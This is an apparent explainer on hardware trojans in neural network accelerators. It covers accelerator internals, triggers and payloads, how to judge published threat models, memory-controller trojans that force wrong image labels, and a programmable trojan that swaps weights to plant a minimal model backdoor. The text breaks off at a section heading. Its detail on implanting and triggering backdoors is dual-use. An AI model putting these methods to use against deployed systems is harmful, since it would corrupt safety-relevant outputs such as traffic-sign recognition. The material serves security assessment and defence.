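# Hardware Trojans in Neural Network Accelerators

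## AI accelerators and hardware trojans: the parts and the terms

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design, manufacture or packaging. The chip works normally except under a condition the attacker chose, when it gives wrong results, leaks data or stops. Security engineers first studied such changes in general-purpose processors and encryption chips. A newer target is the neural network accelerator, a chip or part of a chip whose circuits run neural network arithmetic quickly. Graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and the small AI chips in cameras and cars are accelerators.

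In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) link the growing risk of hardware trojans to a supply chain in which chip designers buy circuit blocks from third parties and send the finished design to an outside factory. But Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), who designed and tested their own trojan in *HAMLOCK*, concede that nobody has observed widespread incidents against deep learning accelerators in the wild. The literature consists mostly of such research designs, and judging them requires some knowledge of how an accelerator works.

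### From weights to an answer

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of artificial neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, which is a number fixed during training. It adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a simple function φ:

activation = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b)

A common choice for φ is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is an activation, an intermediate value that becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer produces the logits, one score for each possible answer, such as a label in an image classifier or a word fragment in a language model. In the simplest case, the network picks the answer with the highest logit.

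Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding, so the core of an accelerator is a large number of multiply-accumulate units, circuits that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. Google's first TPU, in its datacenters since 2015, shows the arrangement at its plainest. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe a grid of 256 by 256 units, 65,536 in all. One layer passes through the chip like this:

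1. Weights leave an 8 GiB external memory, wait briefly in an on-chip queue and move into the grid, where each unit holds one weight.
2. The layer's input activations stream into the grid from a 24 MiB on-chip buffer.
3. The units multiply and add, and the sums collect in a separate memory, the accumulators.
4. An activation unit applies ReLU or a similar function and writes the results back to the buffer, ready for the next layer.
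5. After the last layer, the chip copies the final scores to the host computer.

The grid is a systolic array, in which units pass data to their neighbors in step. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults*, trace a single column. The top unit multiplies the first input by its weight and passes the product down. The second unit adds its own product and passes down the new sum, and so on until the bottom unit outputs the full weighted sum for one neuron. The next column does the same for the next neuron, one clock tick later. Partial results don't have to go back to memory, which saves a good deal of energy.

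When a layer is too large for the grid, the chip splits the table of weights into tiles and runs them in turn, so each unit handles many weights. One speech network that Zhang and colleagues tested has layers of 2,000 neurons with 2,000 inputs each. Such a layer needs 64 tiles on a grid of this size, and a single unit handles up to 64 of its weights.

Newer chips keep these parts and enlarge them. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a "vector unit" computes activation functions and softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. The external memory in current TPUs is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 216 GB of HBM and 128 MB of on-chip memory for the training chip, and 288 GB and 384 MB for the chip that serves models. On-chip memory holds well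 under one percent of what HBM holds, so a large model's weights have to be loaded from HBM again on every pass. In a worked problem in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, a model of 200 billion weights spread over 32 TPUs needs about 10 milliseconds to load its weights once, and it must load them for every step of output. At that rate, a circuit on the memory path handles the chip's whole share of the model up to a hundred times a second.

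Data takes the same route through a GPU, but the hardware is different. A GPU groups its arithmetic units into clusters called streaming multiprocessors. Each cluster has its own small cache, and all of them share a larger cache that sits between them and the external memory. The arithmetic units get operands from registers or shared memory for each calculation, whereas units in a systolic array pass operands to their neighbors. According to NVIDIA, the current Rubin GPU has 224 streaming multiprocessors and 896 Tensor Cores, the company's name for its matrix-multiplying circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* reports that the GPU has 288 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second.

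### One neuron by hand

Suppose a neuron in a network that reads road signs has three inputs, with activations 2, 1 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and a bias of −0.5. The products are 1, −1 and 3, so the running sum goes 1, 0, 3, and adding the bias gives 2.5. ReLU leaves this unchanged. Suppose the last layer doubles it to give "stop" a logit of 5, while other neurons give "speed limit" a logit of 4. The network then answers "stop", but any one of three small changes would make it answer "speed limit" instead.

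| Change | Running sum | With bias | Activation | "Stop" logit | "Speed limit" logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | Stop |
| Third weight becomes −1 | 1, 0, −3 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Speed limit |
| Last running sum becomes 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Speed limit |
| "Speed limit" logit becomes 6 | 1, 0, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | Speed limit |

The changed weight differs from the true one only in its sign, which is a single bit. Flipping other bits can do more damage. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, switching on the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped that bit in one weight of each of five image classifiers on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, and the classifiers' accuracy fell by 56 to 80 percent.

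In the third row the weights are all correct, so a check of the memory would find nothing wrong. The number 3 is 11 in binary, and clearing the higher bit leaves 1. To measure how far errors of this kind can spread, Zhang and colleagues simulated manufacturing defects in a TPU-like grid. With only four faulty units out of about 65,000, accuracy on the speech task dropped from 74.13% to 39.69%. These defects were accidental and active on every input, whereas an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would avoid such a conspicuous drop. The result still shows how much of a network depends on each unit.

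Changing a logit takes the least effort, since the attacker only has to overcome the gap between the two highest logits, which here is 1. The HAMLOCK trojan leaves the network's calculation alone and shifts the final logits.

But most errors are harmless. If the second weight drifts from −1 to −1.1, the "stop" logit falls to 4.8 and the answer doesn't change. Lee and colleagues stress that networks tolerate small random noise, so an attacker has to choose the target carefully. They cite work in which 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips reduced a network to guessing.

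### Trigger and payload

A trojan's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is what it does once active. Most published trojans have rare triggers, because a payload that ran during factory tests would reveal the trojan. A few are always on, and Lee and colleagues explain that these go unnoticed because they affect only certain input images.

*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) divides triggers by structure into combinational and sequential types. A combinational trigger fires when certain signals take certain values at the same moment. A sequential trigger fires after a series of events over many clock cycles, so it needs a counter or other memory to track them. If a trigger fires only on one particular 32-bit value, a random test value has about one chance in 4.3 billion of setting it off. In an accelerator, the triggering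 event may be a special input image, an unusual data value, or a pattern of memory access that normal operation does not produce, such as many reads of the same address. Trojan designers tend to keep the added circuit small, as *CITADEL* (2026) notes, so that the chip's area, power use and speed hardly change.

*TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts payloads into four types: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. On an accelerator, these would mean a wrong answer, stolen weights or inputs, a chip that hangs, and a chip that runs slower or wears out sooner than it should.

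An attacker can insert a trojan at several stages. The seller of a design block, a ready-made circuit that the accelerator's designers license, can hide one in the block's code. A corrupted design tool, the software that turns a circuit description into a physical layout or an FPGA configuration, can add logic or alter what the engineers wrote. The foundry, the factory that makes the chip, can modify the masks that pattern the silicon, though it may not fully know what each part of the design does. At packaging, someone can seal a counterfeit chip inside a genuine-looking case.

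The stage at which a trojan is inserted affects which checks could detect it. A trojan in a purchased design block ends up in every chip made from that design, so comparing the chips with one another won't reveal it. A foundry or packaging house could tamper with only part of a production run, which would leave clean chips for comparison.

### Three neighbors of the hardware trojan

Three other attacks can have the same effects while the circuit stays exactly as its designers intended.

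A model backdoor is hidden behavior in a network's weights that a chosen input pattern activates. The attacker poisons the training data or edits the weights directly so that, for example, a small red square in a picture makes the network report the wrong object. The backdoor works on any sound chip that runs those weights, whereas a hardware trojan is part of the chip, and the same weights give correct answers on other chips. The terms are easy to confuse because some authors call model backdoors "neural trojans" and the input pattern a "trigger". An attacker can also combine the two attacks. In HAMLOCK, the altered model classifies every picture correctly on unaltered hardware, including pictures with the red square, and fails only on the altered chip.

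A firmware implant is malicious code in the low-level software that starts a device and manages its power, clocks and memory. It can be added at the factory, in shipping or through an update. Because firmware is stored data, the owner can in principle compare it with the manufacturer's copy and overwrite it, but an update can't remove a hardware trojan, which is part of the chip's circuitry.

A fault attack makes a correctly built chip err while it runs. Some methods, such as lasers and electromagnetic pulses, need physical access. Others disturb the power supply or the clock. Rowhammer needs only a program that reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from the cells next to them and bits there flip. GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack on GPUs, produced only eight bit flips across four memory banks, with error correction off. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues,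 2026), from the same group, reported 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs. With error correction on, the group still crashed an A6000 about once an hour and showed that an ordinary user could gain full control of the system. All four cards use GDDR6 memory, not the HBM used in the largest datacenter chips.

For someone investigating a suspicious result, the main difference between Rowhammer and a hardware trojan is that reloading the weights does not remove the trojan. Reloading does repair a bit that Rowhammer flipped, at least until the next attack. A trojan can also act with no hostile program running on the machine.

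### Three kinds of platform

An attacker can target a trojan more easily when the circuit closely matches the network it runs. A fixed-function accelerator has circuits laid out for one network or a narrow family of networks, usually to save power in a small "edge" device, meaning one outside the datacenter. On such a chip, a given wire may carry the same neuron's output every time, so an attacker who knows the layout can find the wire for a particular neuron. Amgain and colleagues focus on custom edge chips and FPGAs and exclude commercial GPUs.

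An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. A bitstream can therefore add a malicious circuit to a chip that was manufactured without one. This circuit still counts as a hardware trojan because, once loaded, it is as much a part of the chip's logic as the rest.

Datacenter GPUs and TPUs are programmable. Google calls the TPU an application-specific chip, but the application is neural networks in general. Even the first TPU took its instructions from a host computer, and Jouppi and colleagues tested it on six quite different production networks. On these machines, one multiply-accumulate unit may work on a translation model and, a moment later, an image model, and the numbers it receives have no labels showing which neuron or customer they belong to. Security researchers call this gap between raw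 numbers and their meaning in the model a semantic gap. A trojan that targets one particular answer has to work out which numbers matter to that answer.

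## What an attacker must know and control, and how to read the reported numbers

Published attacks deal with the semantic gap in different ways. Some assume that the attacker has the trained model. Others assume control of the compiler, or a way to reprogram the trojan once the chip is in use. These assumptions, usually listed under "threat model", are worth reading before the results, because even an attack that succeeds in every test is no danger to a chip if its assumptions don't hold there.

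The table lists five questions to ask about any claimed attack. Its last column applies them to the trojan that Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut built in *FINN-Tro* (2026). They altered FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit, so that it added a trojan to the circuits it produced.

| Question | More realistic if | Less realistic if | FINN-Tro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inserts the trojan? | One person with access to design files or tools could do it | Several companies would have to cooperate | Anyone who controls part of the compiler |
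| Does the attacker know the model at that time? | The payload works on any model, or the attacker can reprogram it later | The circuit must match weights that don't exist yet | No need for the weights or training data |
| How does the trigger reach the chip? | Ordinary use supplies it | The attacker must place exact values in the chip's memory | A counter on the chip counts inputs |
| Does the attacker need to see the result? | The attacker only wants errors or downtime | The attacker must measure the chip or collect its outputs | No, if the aim is wrong answers |
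| What did the researchers run it on? | Manufactured silicon of similar size | A simulation of a small circuit | An FPGA board running two small image classifiers |

### Access and knowledge

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) argue that one person with access to the files could insert a trojan after a clean design has left the company that made it, and that normal production would carry the change through unnoticed. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) estimate that a rogue insider at a factory could add their trojan to a finished layout in little over an hour.

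But their targets were encryption circuits, which have an obvious secret to steal, the key. An accelerator's designers usually finish the chip before anyone has trained the models it will run. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues conclude that a trojan aimed at one model must therefore be programmable. In their demonstration on a Xilinx accelerator, the attacker hides a dormant circuit in the design, later gets into a device in use, copies its model and loads the trojan with altered weights. This requires two separate breaches, which the researchers consider within reach of states and multinational corporations.

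The attacker in HAMLOCK (Amgain et al.) knows the whole model and can edit its weights. On a chip that runs many models, the attack also relies on control of the vendor's software to send the altered neurons to the altered circuits. For a datacenter GPU, an assessor should count that control as a second breach.

FINN-Tro avoids most of this because the compiler handles the model last. The compiler can identify which circuit will output the logits, and the trojan changes only the logits. The attacker picks the wrong answer by its class number, such as "class 3", and may not know what that class stands for without the model.

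### Getting the trigger in and the result out

A trigger hidden in an input has to survive any processing between the attacker and the circuit. Software may crop and resize a picture before the accelerator receives it, and a language model's software converts text into numbers before any arithmetic starts. An attacker who can only send requests therefore has at best indirect control over the bits on the chip. A copy of the model helps because the attacker can use it to work out in advance which values a request will produce.

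An attacker doesn't need to deliver a special input to activate a trojan with a counter trigger. *TroPUF* (2026), a study of trojans in chip-identification circuits, notes that this kind of trigger depends on how many events have occurred, not on the data. But unless the attacker can keep track of the count, they can't choose which user or input gets the wrong answer.

Whether the attacker needs to see the trojan's effect depends on the goal. The trojans that Perez and Pagliarini built leak an encryption key through the chip's power consumption, so the attacker must be able to measure that power. Few outsiders could do so in a guarded datacenter. Disruption is easier because the attacker doesn't need to see any output to slow a system down, cause floods of false positives or lower accuracy. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025)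 lists all three among the aims of people who attack AI systems.

Smith and Ingram also warn that academic attacks on AI often ignore operating conditions and may fail in practice, and that ordinary break-ins are often more practical. They are discussing mathematically crafted inputs, but the comparison with break-ins is fair for trojans too. An attacker who already controls the software that loads the model could use it to change the model's answers, so a trojan would have to offer something more, such as surviving a reinstallation or escaping a check of the weights.

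### What a demonstration proves

Amgain and colleagues took their area and power figures from design software, using a library for an old 45-nanometer process, and did not make a chip. The figures are reasonable evidence that the circuit is small, but they don't show how it behaves in silicon. Ahmed and colleagues, and Warnecke and colleagues, went further by running their trojans on FPGA boards at close to normal speed. An FPGA builds its logic out of lookup tables, which are small configurable memories, so its area figures don't translate directly to a custom chip.

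When Perez and Pagliarini built a hardware trojan into a 65-nanometer chip with four encryption cores, they noted that very few researchers had shown a working one in silicon. The attack succeeded on every sample they tested despite manufacturing variation, but the chip contained no neural network hardware.

Academic test circuits are also often much smaller than production designs. According to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025), many standard ones have 1,000 to 10,000 gates, while production designs routinely have between a million and 100 million.

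### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker wants, but researchers differ over which inputs to count. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) leaves out inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, since these would count as successes without any attack. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses only inputs that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added.

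Suppose a test set has 1,000 road-sign pictures, including 100 of speed-limit signs, and the attacker wants the model to label every picture "speed limit". Without the trigger, the model labels 800 of the other 900 pictures correctly. With the trigger, it labels 720 of those 800 "speed limit", along with 40 of the 100 it had mislabeled and all 100 real speed-limit signs. The success rate is then 86% over all the pictures, 84% by Riaz and Yu's rule, and 90% if only the 800 originally labeled correctly count.

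All three figures apply only when the trigger arrives intact. The HAMLOCK tests used a small square pasted directly into the image files, so their success rates of up to 100% don't cover a sticker photographed at an angle in the rain. Moving to real hardware can also lower the rate. Warnecke and colleagues designed their backdoor to succeed 90% of the time before quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits. On the FPGA, it succeeded 78.15% of the time, even with more weights changed.

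A low rate isn't reassuring either. In work on model backdoors, Riaz and Yu show that an attacker can lower the rate on purpose to weaken the signs that detectors look for. The attacker then tries inputs on a private copy of the model and sends only the ones that work. To test inputs this way with a hardware trojan, the attacker would need a matching chip or a good simulation of it.

### Loss of clean accuracy

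Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide a serious fault. If a test set of 10,000 pictures has 100 stop signs and the trojan makes the network misread 30 of them, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. If the trojan turns 25 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right, accuracy doesn't change at all, even though 50 answers did.

Whether a tester notices a trojan also depends on the baseline. In the Xilinx work, quantization alone lowered accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%. A tester comparing a suspect chip with the original, unquantized model would expect a drop of about three points and could miss a small effect from a trojan. Comparing the chip's answers one by one with those of the same quantized model in software would be a much more sensitive test.

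With a counter trigger, the trojan's designer can choose almost any loss of accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues tested six versions of their trojan on two networks, and accuracy fell by between 0.90 and 82.84 percentage points. Some versions acted on every fifth input, and others acted on every input from the fifth onward. A trojan that acted on one input in a million would lower accuracy by at most 0.0001 points, which is too little for an ordinary accuracy test to detect.

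### Overhead

Percentage overhead depends on the size of the original circuit as much as on the trojan. FINN-Tro increased the use of on-chip memory blocks by up to 6.90% on the smaller network and 1.01% on the larger. Both increases come to about 0.7% of the FPGA's memory blocks. The percentages differ because the smaller design occupied 10.36% of those blocks and the larger one 71.07%. Similarly, HAMLOCK's circuit has a fixed size, but its reported power overhead ranges from about 0.01% to 3.4%, depending on the accelerator around it.

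Percentages are even less useful on a large chip. NVIDIA gives its Blackwell GPUs 208 billion transistors, so an overhead of 0.01% would be:

208,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 20,800,000 transistors

A simple logic gate takes about four transistors, which makes this roughly five million gates, 500 times as many as the larger academic test circuits have. On the newer Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA says has 336 billion transistors, the same percentage would be about 34 million transistors. An attacker could hide a whole processor in that space. A trojan of 2,000 transistors would take up about a millionth of one percent of a Blackwell GPU.

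An assessor should therefore convert a reported percentage into gates or transistors before applying it to another chip. A small overhead doesn't establish that a laboratory would be unable to measure the addition. Amgain and colleagues infer from their overhead that chip tests would miss the trojan, but they didn't run any. Some trojans add no area. Dorschel and colleagues swap standard cells, the ready-made gates from which designers assemble a chip, for others of the same width that perform a different function.

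### Triggers that fire by accident

A trojan on a fast chip may check so many values that one matches its trigger by chance before the chosen moment. Suppose it compares 10¹² values a second with a stored pattern, and every bit is random. A pattern of *n* bits then appears by chance 10¹² ÷ 2ⁿ times a second, on average. A Blackwell GPU could read 64-bit words from its external memory at about this rate, based on NVIDIA's statement that Rubin's 22 terabytes a second is 2.8 times Blackwell's speed.

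| Pattern length | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 233 times a second | 2.3 million times a second |
| 64 bits | Once in 213 days | Once in 31 minutes |
| 96 bits | Once in 2.5 billion years | Once in 250,000 years |

With a 32-bit pattern, the payload would run constantly and probably show up in the first factory test. A 64-bit pattern is unlikely to set off the payload by accident in a bench test of one chip, but across a fleet it would do so about 47 times a day, usually on a different machine each time. The operator might attribute these scattered errors to ordinary faults.

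The rate also depends on where the trojan sits. A single circuit that compares one value per tick of a 1 GHz clock checks 10⁹ values a second, a thousandth of the rate in the table. A 64-bit pattern would then appear once in 585 years on one chip, or once every three weeks across 10,000 chips. But triggers considered very rare in the research literature can still be too common for a working chip. *DETERRENT* (2022), which describes a method for finding trojans, puts the chance of setting off a trigger made of 12 rare signals at one in 10¹² per random test. At a billion checks a second, such a trigger would go off about once every 17 minutes.

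Real data isn't random, though, and this can make the figures much higher or lower. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the number's rough size, and seven for the remaining digits. Most weights are similar in size, so a few exponents dominate. In the language models that *ZipServ* (2026) examines, the three most common of the 256 possible exponents account for more than 67% of all weights. On average, each of the three is about 57 times as common as it would be in random data.

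A 64-bit word holds four such weights. If all four weights in the pattern have exponents this common, and neighboring weights are independent, the pattern appears 57⁴, or about ten million, times as often as the random calculation predicts. The gap between appearances shrinks from 213 days to less than two seconds. Activations can be even more skewed. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one group of activations in a language model in which 93.23% of the values were exactly zero, so a trigger set to a pattern of all zeros would fire almost constantly.

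Other patterns would never appear. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only about 40 of the 256 exponents occur in the weights of recent language models. A trigger that includes one of the unused exponents could go years without firing on those weights. To activate it, the attacker would have to get a value that ordinary models don't contain onto the chip, which brings back the problem of delivery.

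Because the chip reloads the same weights repeatedly, a trigger pattern among them may set off the trojan on every reload. If the pattern isn't among the weights of the model in use, weight traffic can't set off the trojan until the operator installs another model. So when a paper gives the trigger pattern, an assessor with access to the model should search the weights for it instead of relying on the random estimate.

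## Trojans that alter weights and activations as they move through memory

An attacker can corrupt memory traffic as well as use it as a trigger. Every weight that doesn't fit on the chip passes through the memory controller, as do the activations that the chip stores in external memory between layers. This controller is the circuit that turns the chip's requests for data into signals for the external memory. A trojan in or near it can alter both weights and activations without modifying any of the thousands of multiply-accumulate units.

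The controller also has information that narrows the semantic gap: the address, direction (read or write) and data of each request. Most accelerators work through a network one layer at a time, so the order and size of the requests follow the network's structure. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) describes an attack that fully recovered the structure of well-known image networks from such patterns. Encrypting the data doesn't hide these patterns. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of information leaks, cites work that reverse-engineered encrypted models from an accelerator's memory accesses. Those attackers had to observe the memory traffic from outside, whereas a trojan in the controller handles it directly. The trojan also handles the values if they arrive unencrypted. According to *CloakLM* (2026), weights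 are unencrypted in the HBM of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs even in confidential-computing mode.

GPU traffic is harder to interpret. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) tried to reconstruct networks from memory addresses, timing and the host computer's commands to an NVIDIA GPU. One layer can run as more than ten separate GPU programs and a whole network as 65 to 1,500, so it is hard to tell where a layer ends. When they classified each program by its own traffic alone, they got about 30% wrong. They reconstructed networks accurately only after adding a method from speech recognition that used the order in which layers usually occur. An attacker can run such software later on recorded traffic, but it would be far too large for a trojan of a few thousand gates.

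### A trojan in the memory controller

*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a trojan that relies on these patterns. Earlier trojans for neural networks assumed the attacker had access to the trained model, the compiler and the hardware. This one needs one dishonest supplier to sell the accelerator's designers a ready-made memory controller. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adds a second payload and more tests. Both versions attack image classifiers and activate when the classifier receives a special picture.

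The trojan has to find that image among everything else the chip reads. In the 2020 simulations, input images made up less than 1% of the data read from memory, and less than 0.2% for VGG, a classifier with many weights. Checking all the traffic would waste power and set off the payload by accident, so the trojan waits for signs that the network has finished one image and is about to start the next.

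Those signs come from the way image classifiers are usually built, with convolutional layers first and one or more fully connected layers at the end. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights across the picture and uses each weight many times. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, so it reads many weights and writes few results. The trojan counts reads and writes, treats a burst of writes as the end of a layer, and compares each layer's ratio of reads to writes with the previous layer's. A very steep drop in this ratio means that a new picture is coming in.

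AlexNet, an early image classifier, shows how steep the drop can be. Its last layer reads 4,096 activations and about 4.1 million weights, and writes 1,000 scores. The first layer then reads about 155,000 picture values and 35,000 weights, and writes about 290,000 activations. If the chip reads each number only once, the ratios are:

| Pictures processed together | Reads per write, last layer | Reads per write, first layer | Drop |
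|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,100 | 0.65 | about 6,300-fold |
| 64 | 68 | 0.53 | about 130-fold |

Hu and colleagues set the trojan to react to a drop of more than 2,000-fold. They tested this rule on three accelerator configurations, including a TPU, and it identified the last layer of most of the networks. But the rule would fail on a chip that processes 64 pictures together, as in the second row of the table. Such a chip reads the last layer's weights once for the whole group and writes 64 sets of scores, so the drop would be too small to trigger the trojan. The attacker could choose a lower threshold, since the ratio between most other layers was between 0 and 2, but would have to choose it before the chip is sold, without knowing how buyers will group their pictures.

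### Recognizing the trigger picture

A trigger that relies on a marker at a fixed position could easily get lost, because it has to survive cropping, resizing and camera noise, and because the memory delivers the picture in small pieces. A typical request carries 64 bytes, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

The trigger is the Sierpinski carpet, a pattern that repeats at every scale. It is a square with a hole in the middle, surrounded by smaller copies of itself. The trojan converts each block of the image to black and white and measures the share that is black. The first block with a preset share of black becomes the reference. The trojan then counts later blocks that have a similar share of black and match the reference in about 90% of their pixels. When it finds enough, it activates the payload. The carpet still has these near-identical blocks after resizing,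 and few ordinary photographs contain so many.

In the 2020 tests, the trojan recognized the pattern 89% of the time after software had cropped it from 900 by 900 pixels to 256 by 256, and 97.3% of the time after random rotations of up to 40 degrees. The rate was 91% with heavy cropping, rotation and blur combined. Hu and colleagues applied these changes to image files and assumed that the trojan had already located the picture in the traffic. Nobody measured the success rate of the whole chain, from camera to active payload.

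With one reference block, ordinary photographs set off the trojan in 0.02% of cases. (The text of the 2019 paper gives 0.2%, but the tables in both papers give 0.02%.) At 0.02%, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would start the payload by accident about every three minutes. With two reference blocks, none of the 1.28 million photographs in the ImageNet collection set off the trojan. The same camera would take that many pictures in about 12 hours, so this result does not rule out accidental triggers over longer use.

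### Spoiling the answer or choosing it

Once active, the payload runs for a preset period. The 2019 version sets a random share of the activations to zero as the chip writes them to memory. The trojan has little time to change a value during a write, and zero is the easiest replacement because clearing a register takes only one extra gate. The trojan doesn't change the stored weights, so the network recovers when the payload stops.

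The researchers simulated this payload in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. When they set 30% of the convolutional layers' outputs to zero, a ResNet classifier lost 95% of its original accuracy. Errors in the fully connected layers reduced accuracy roughly in proportion to the number of errors, which would let an attacker choose a milder loss.

The 2020 version changes the picture as the chip reads it, to force a particular answer. Storing a complete replacement picture would take about 100 times as much chip area as the simpler trojan, so Hu and colleagues stored a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, optimized in advance to make classifiers report a chosen class. The trojan inserts the patch into the picture and blanks out the pixels around it. This produced the chosen answer more than 80% of the time on the four networks used to design the patches, but less than 2% of the time without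 the blanking.

The success rate was above 60% on four other networks. These were larger or smaller versions of the networks used in the design, such as VGG16 and VGG19, which are larger versions of VGG11, so the result is weak evidence that the patch would work on an unrelated network.

| Version | Area | Share of memory controller | Share of a first-generation TPU | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
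| Wrong answers | 807 µm² | 0.09% | 0.00024% | 37.5 µW |
| Chosen answer | 2,161 µm² | 0.24% | 0.00065% | 203.4 µW |

These figures come from design software for a 28-nanometer process, in which a simple gate takes up roughly half a square micrometer. The smaller trojan therefore takes up as much area as about 1,600 gates. The percentages in the third column are approximate because the researchers estimated the controller's area for a 22-nanometer process.

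The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or control of its compiler, but must know what kind of network the chip will run. The trojan relies on convolutional layers at the start, a fully connected layer at the end and, for the patch, a particular order of pixels in memory. A language model's memory traffic contains no picture, and nearly all its layers read large tables of weights, so both parts of the trigger would fail. Amgain and colleagues also object that a trigger based on statistics like these would need a much larger circuit to recognize a small mark on otherwise varied pictures.

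### A trojan without a target

A model backdoor can respond to a small mark on one kind of sign. To create one inside the chip, the attacker has to change particular weights. Those weights usually don't exist when the chip is made, so the trojan that Warnecke and colleagues presented in December 2024 is programmable, with a list of replacements that starts out empty. Once the attacker has copied the model and worked out which few weights to change, they fill the list with the new weights and the memory addresses of the old ones. The trojan then replaces the old weights with the new ones whenever the chip loads them.

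The people who build the circuit and the people who compute the new weights would not need to know the details of each other's work. An attacker could also put the dormant circuit in every car of a model line and arm it only in selected cars.

The researchers built the trojan into the DPU, the accelerator in Xilinx's Vitis AI package, which customers load onto an FPGA. A conventional processor on the same chip controls the DPU and sends it instructions. The DPU's LOAD engine copies weights and input data from external memory into an on-chip buffer, where the arithmetic circuits read them.

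The trojan sits in the LOAD engine. It compares the address in each load instruction with a list of target addresses, and when one matches, it sends stored replacement weights to the buffer instead of the real ones. The arithmetic circuits then work normally on the replaced weights. The model file and the copy in external memory stay the same, so a cryptographic check of either would pass.

This attack has two triggers. A matching address activates the hardware trojan on every run of the target model. The mark on the sign then activates the backdoor that the swapped weights create. On a picture without the mark, the trojan is still active, but the network should give the right answer.

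The trojan is fragile because it relies on addresses. If a software update moves the model to another part of memory, the swaps stop. If the update puts a different model at the old addresses, the trojan would replace some of that model's weights, which could cause obvious errors. Warnecke and colleagues write that the trojan stays dormant for every other model, but an address check alone can't guarantee this. They suggest changing the order in which weights reach the chip, which would stop the trojan from finding its targets but wouldn't reveal that it is there.

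### The minimal backdoor

The trojan has room for only a few replacements. Ordinary model backdoors can change thousands of weights, so the researchers looked for one that changes as few as possible. If θ stands for the original weights, δ for the changes, *x* for a picture of a stop sign and *T* for the mark, the task is:

minimize the number of nonzero entries in δ

so that f(*x*; θ + δ) = "stop" and f(*x* + *T*; θ + δ) = "right of way"

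Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a large network, so they approximated one. They found the neuron that the mark influences most and adjusted only the weights in the network's last layer, with a penalty to discourage unnecessary changes. They then applied the changes one at a time, starting with the largest, until the backdoor worked 90% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the original training data. The team used 30 photographs of stop signs they had taken in their own city.

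Penalizing the number of changed weights produced the shortest lists, but it allowed very large changes, which caused problems during quantization. The table compares the methods on a VGG-16 network that recognizes traffic signs.

| Method | Changes, mark covers 2.25% of picture | After quantization | Changes, mark covers 6.25% | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier backdoor method | 1,092 | 1,092 | 60 | 60 |
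| Penalty on the number of changes | 13 | 43,739 | 2 | 43,739 |
| Penalty on the total size of changes | 80 | 80 | 7 | 7 |

Quantization divides the range between the smallest and largest weight into equal steps. The DPU's 8-bit format has 256 of them. If the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, the paper's formula turns a weight of 0.05 into the integer 63. If the backdoor then raises one other weight to 0.5, the steps become three times as wide, and the weight of 0.05 is stored as −64 even though the attacker didn't change it. The other weights in the layer shift too, so the trojan would have to replace almost the whole layer. Penalizing the total size of the changes avoids this but requires changing a few more weights.

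The number of changes needed varies widely. With the smaller mark, three other traffic-sign networks needed between 499 and 654. A face-recognition network with more than ten million weights in its last layer needed only five, with a mark covering about 7% of the picture. An attacker who has to fix the size of the trojan's memory before the model exists can't know how many changes the model will need, and would have to leave spare room.

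A model may also change after the attacker has copied it. The researchers retrained three networks slightly, as a software update might, and inserted their backdoors into the new versions. In software, the average success rates were still between 79% and 92%.

### The traffic-sign test on the chip

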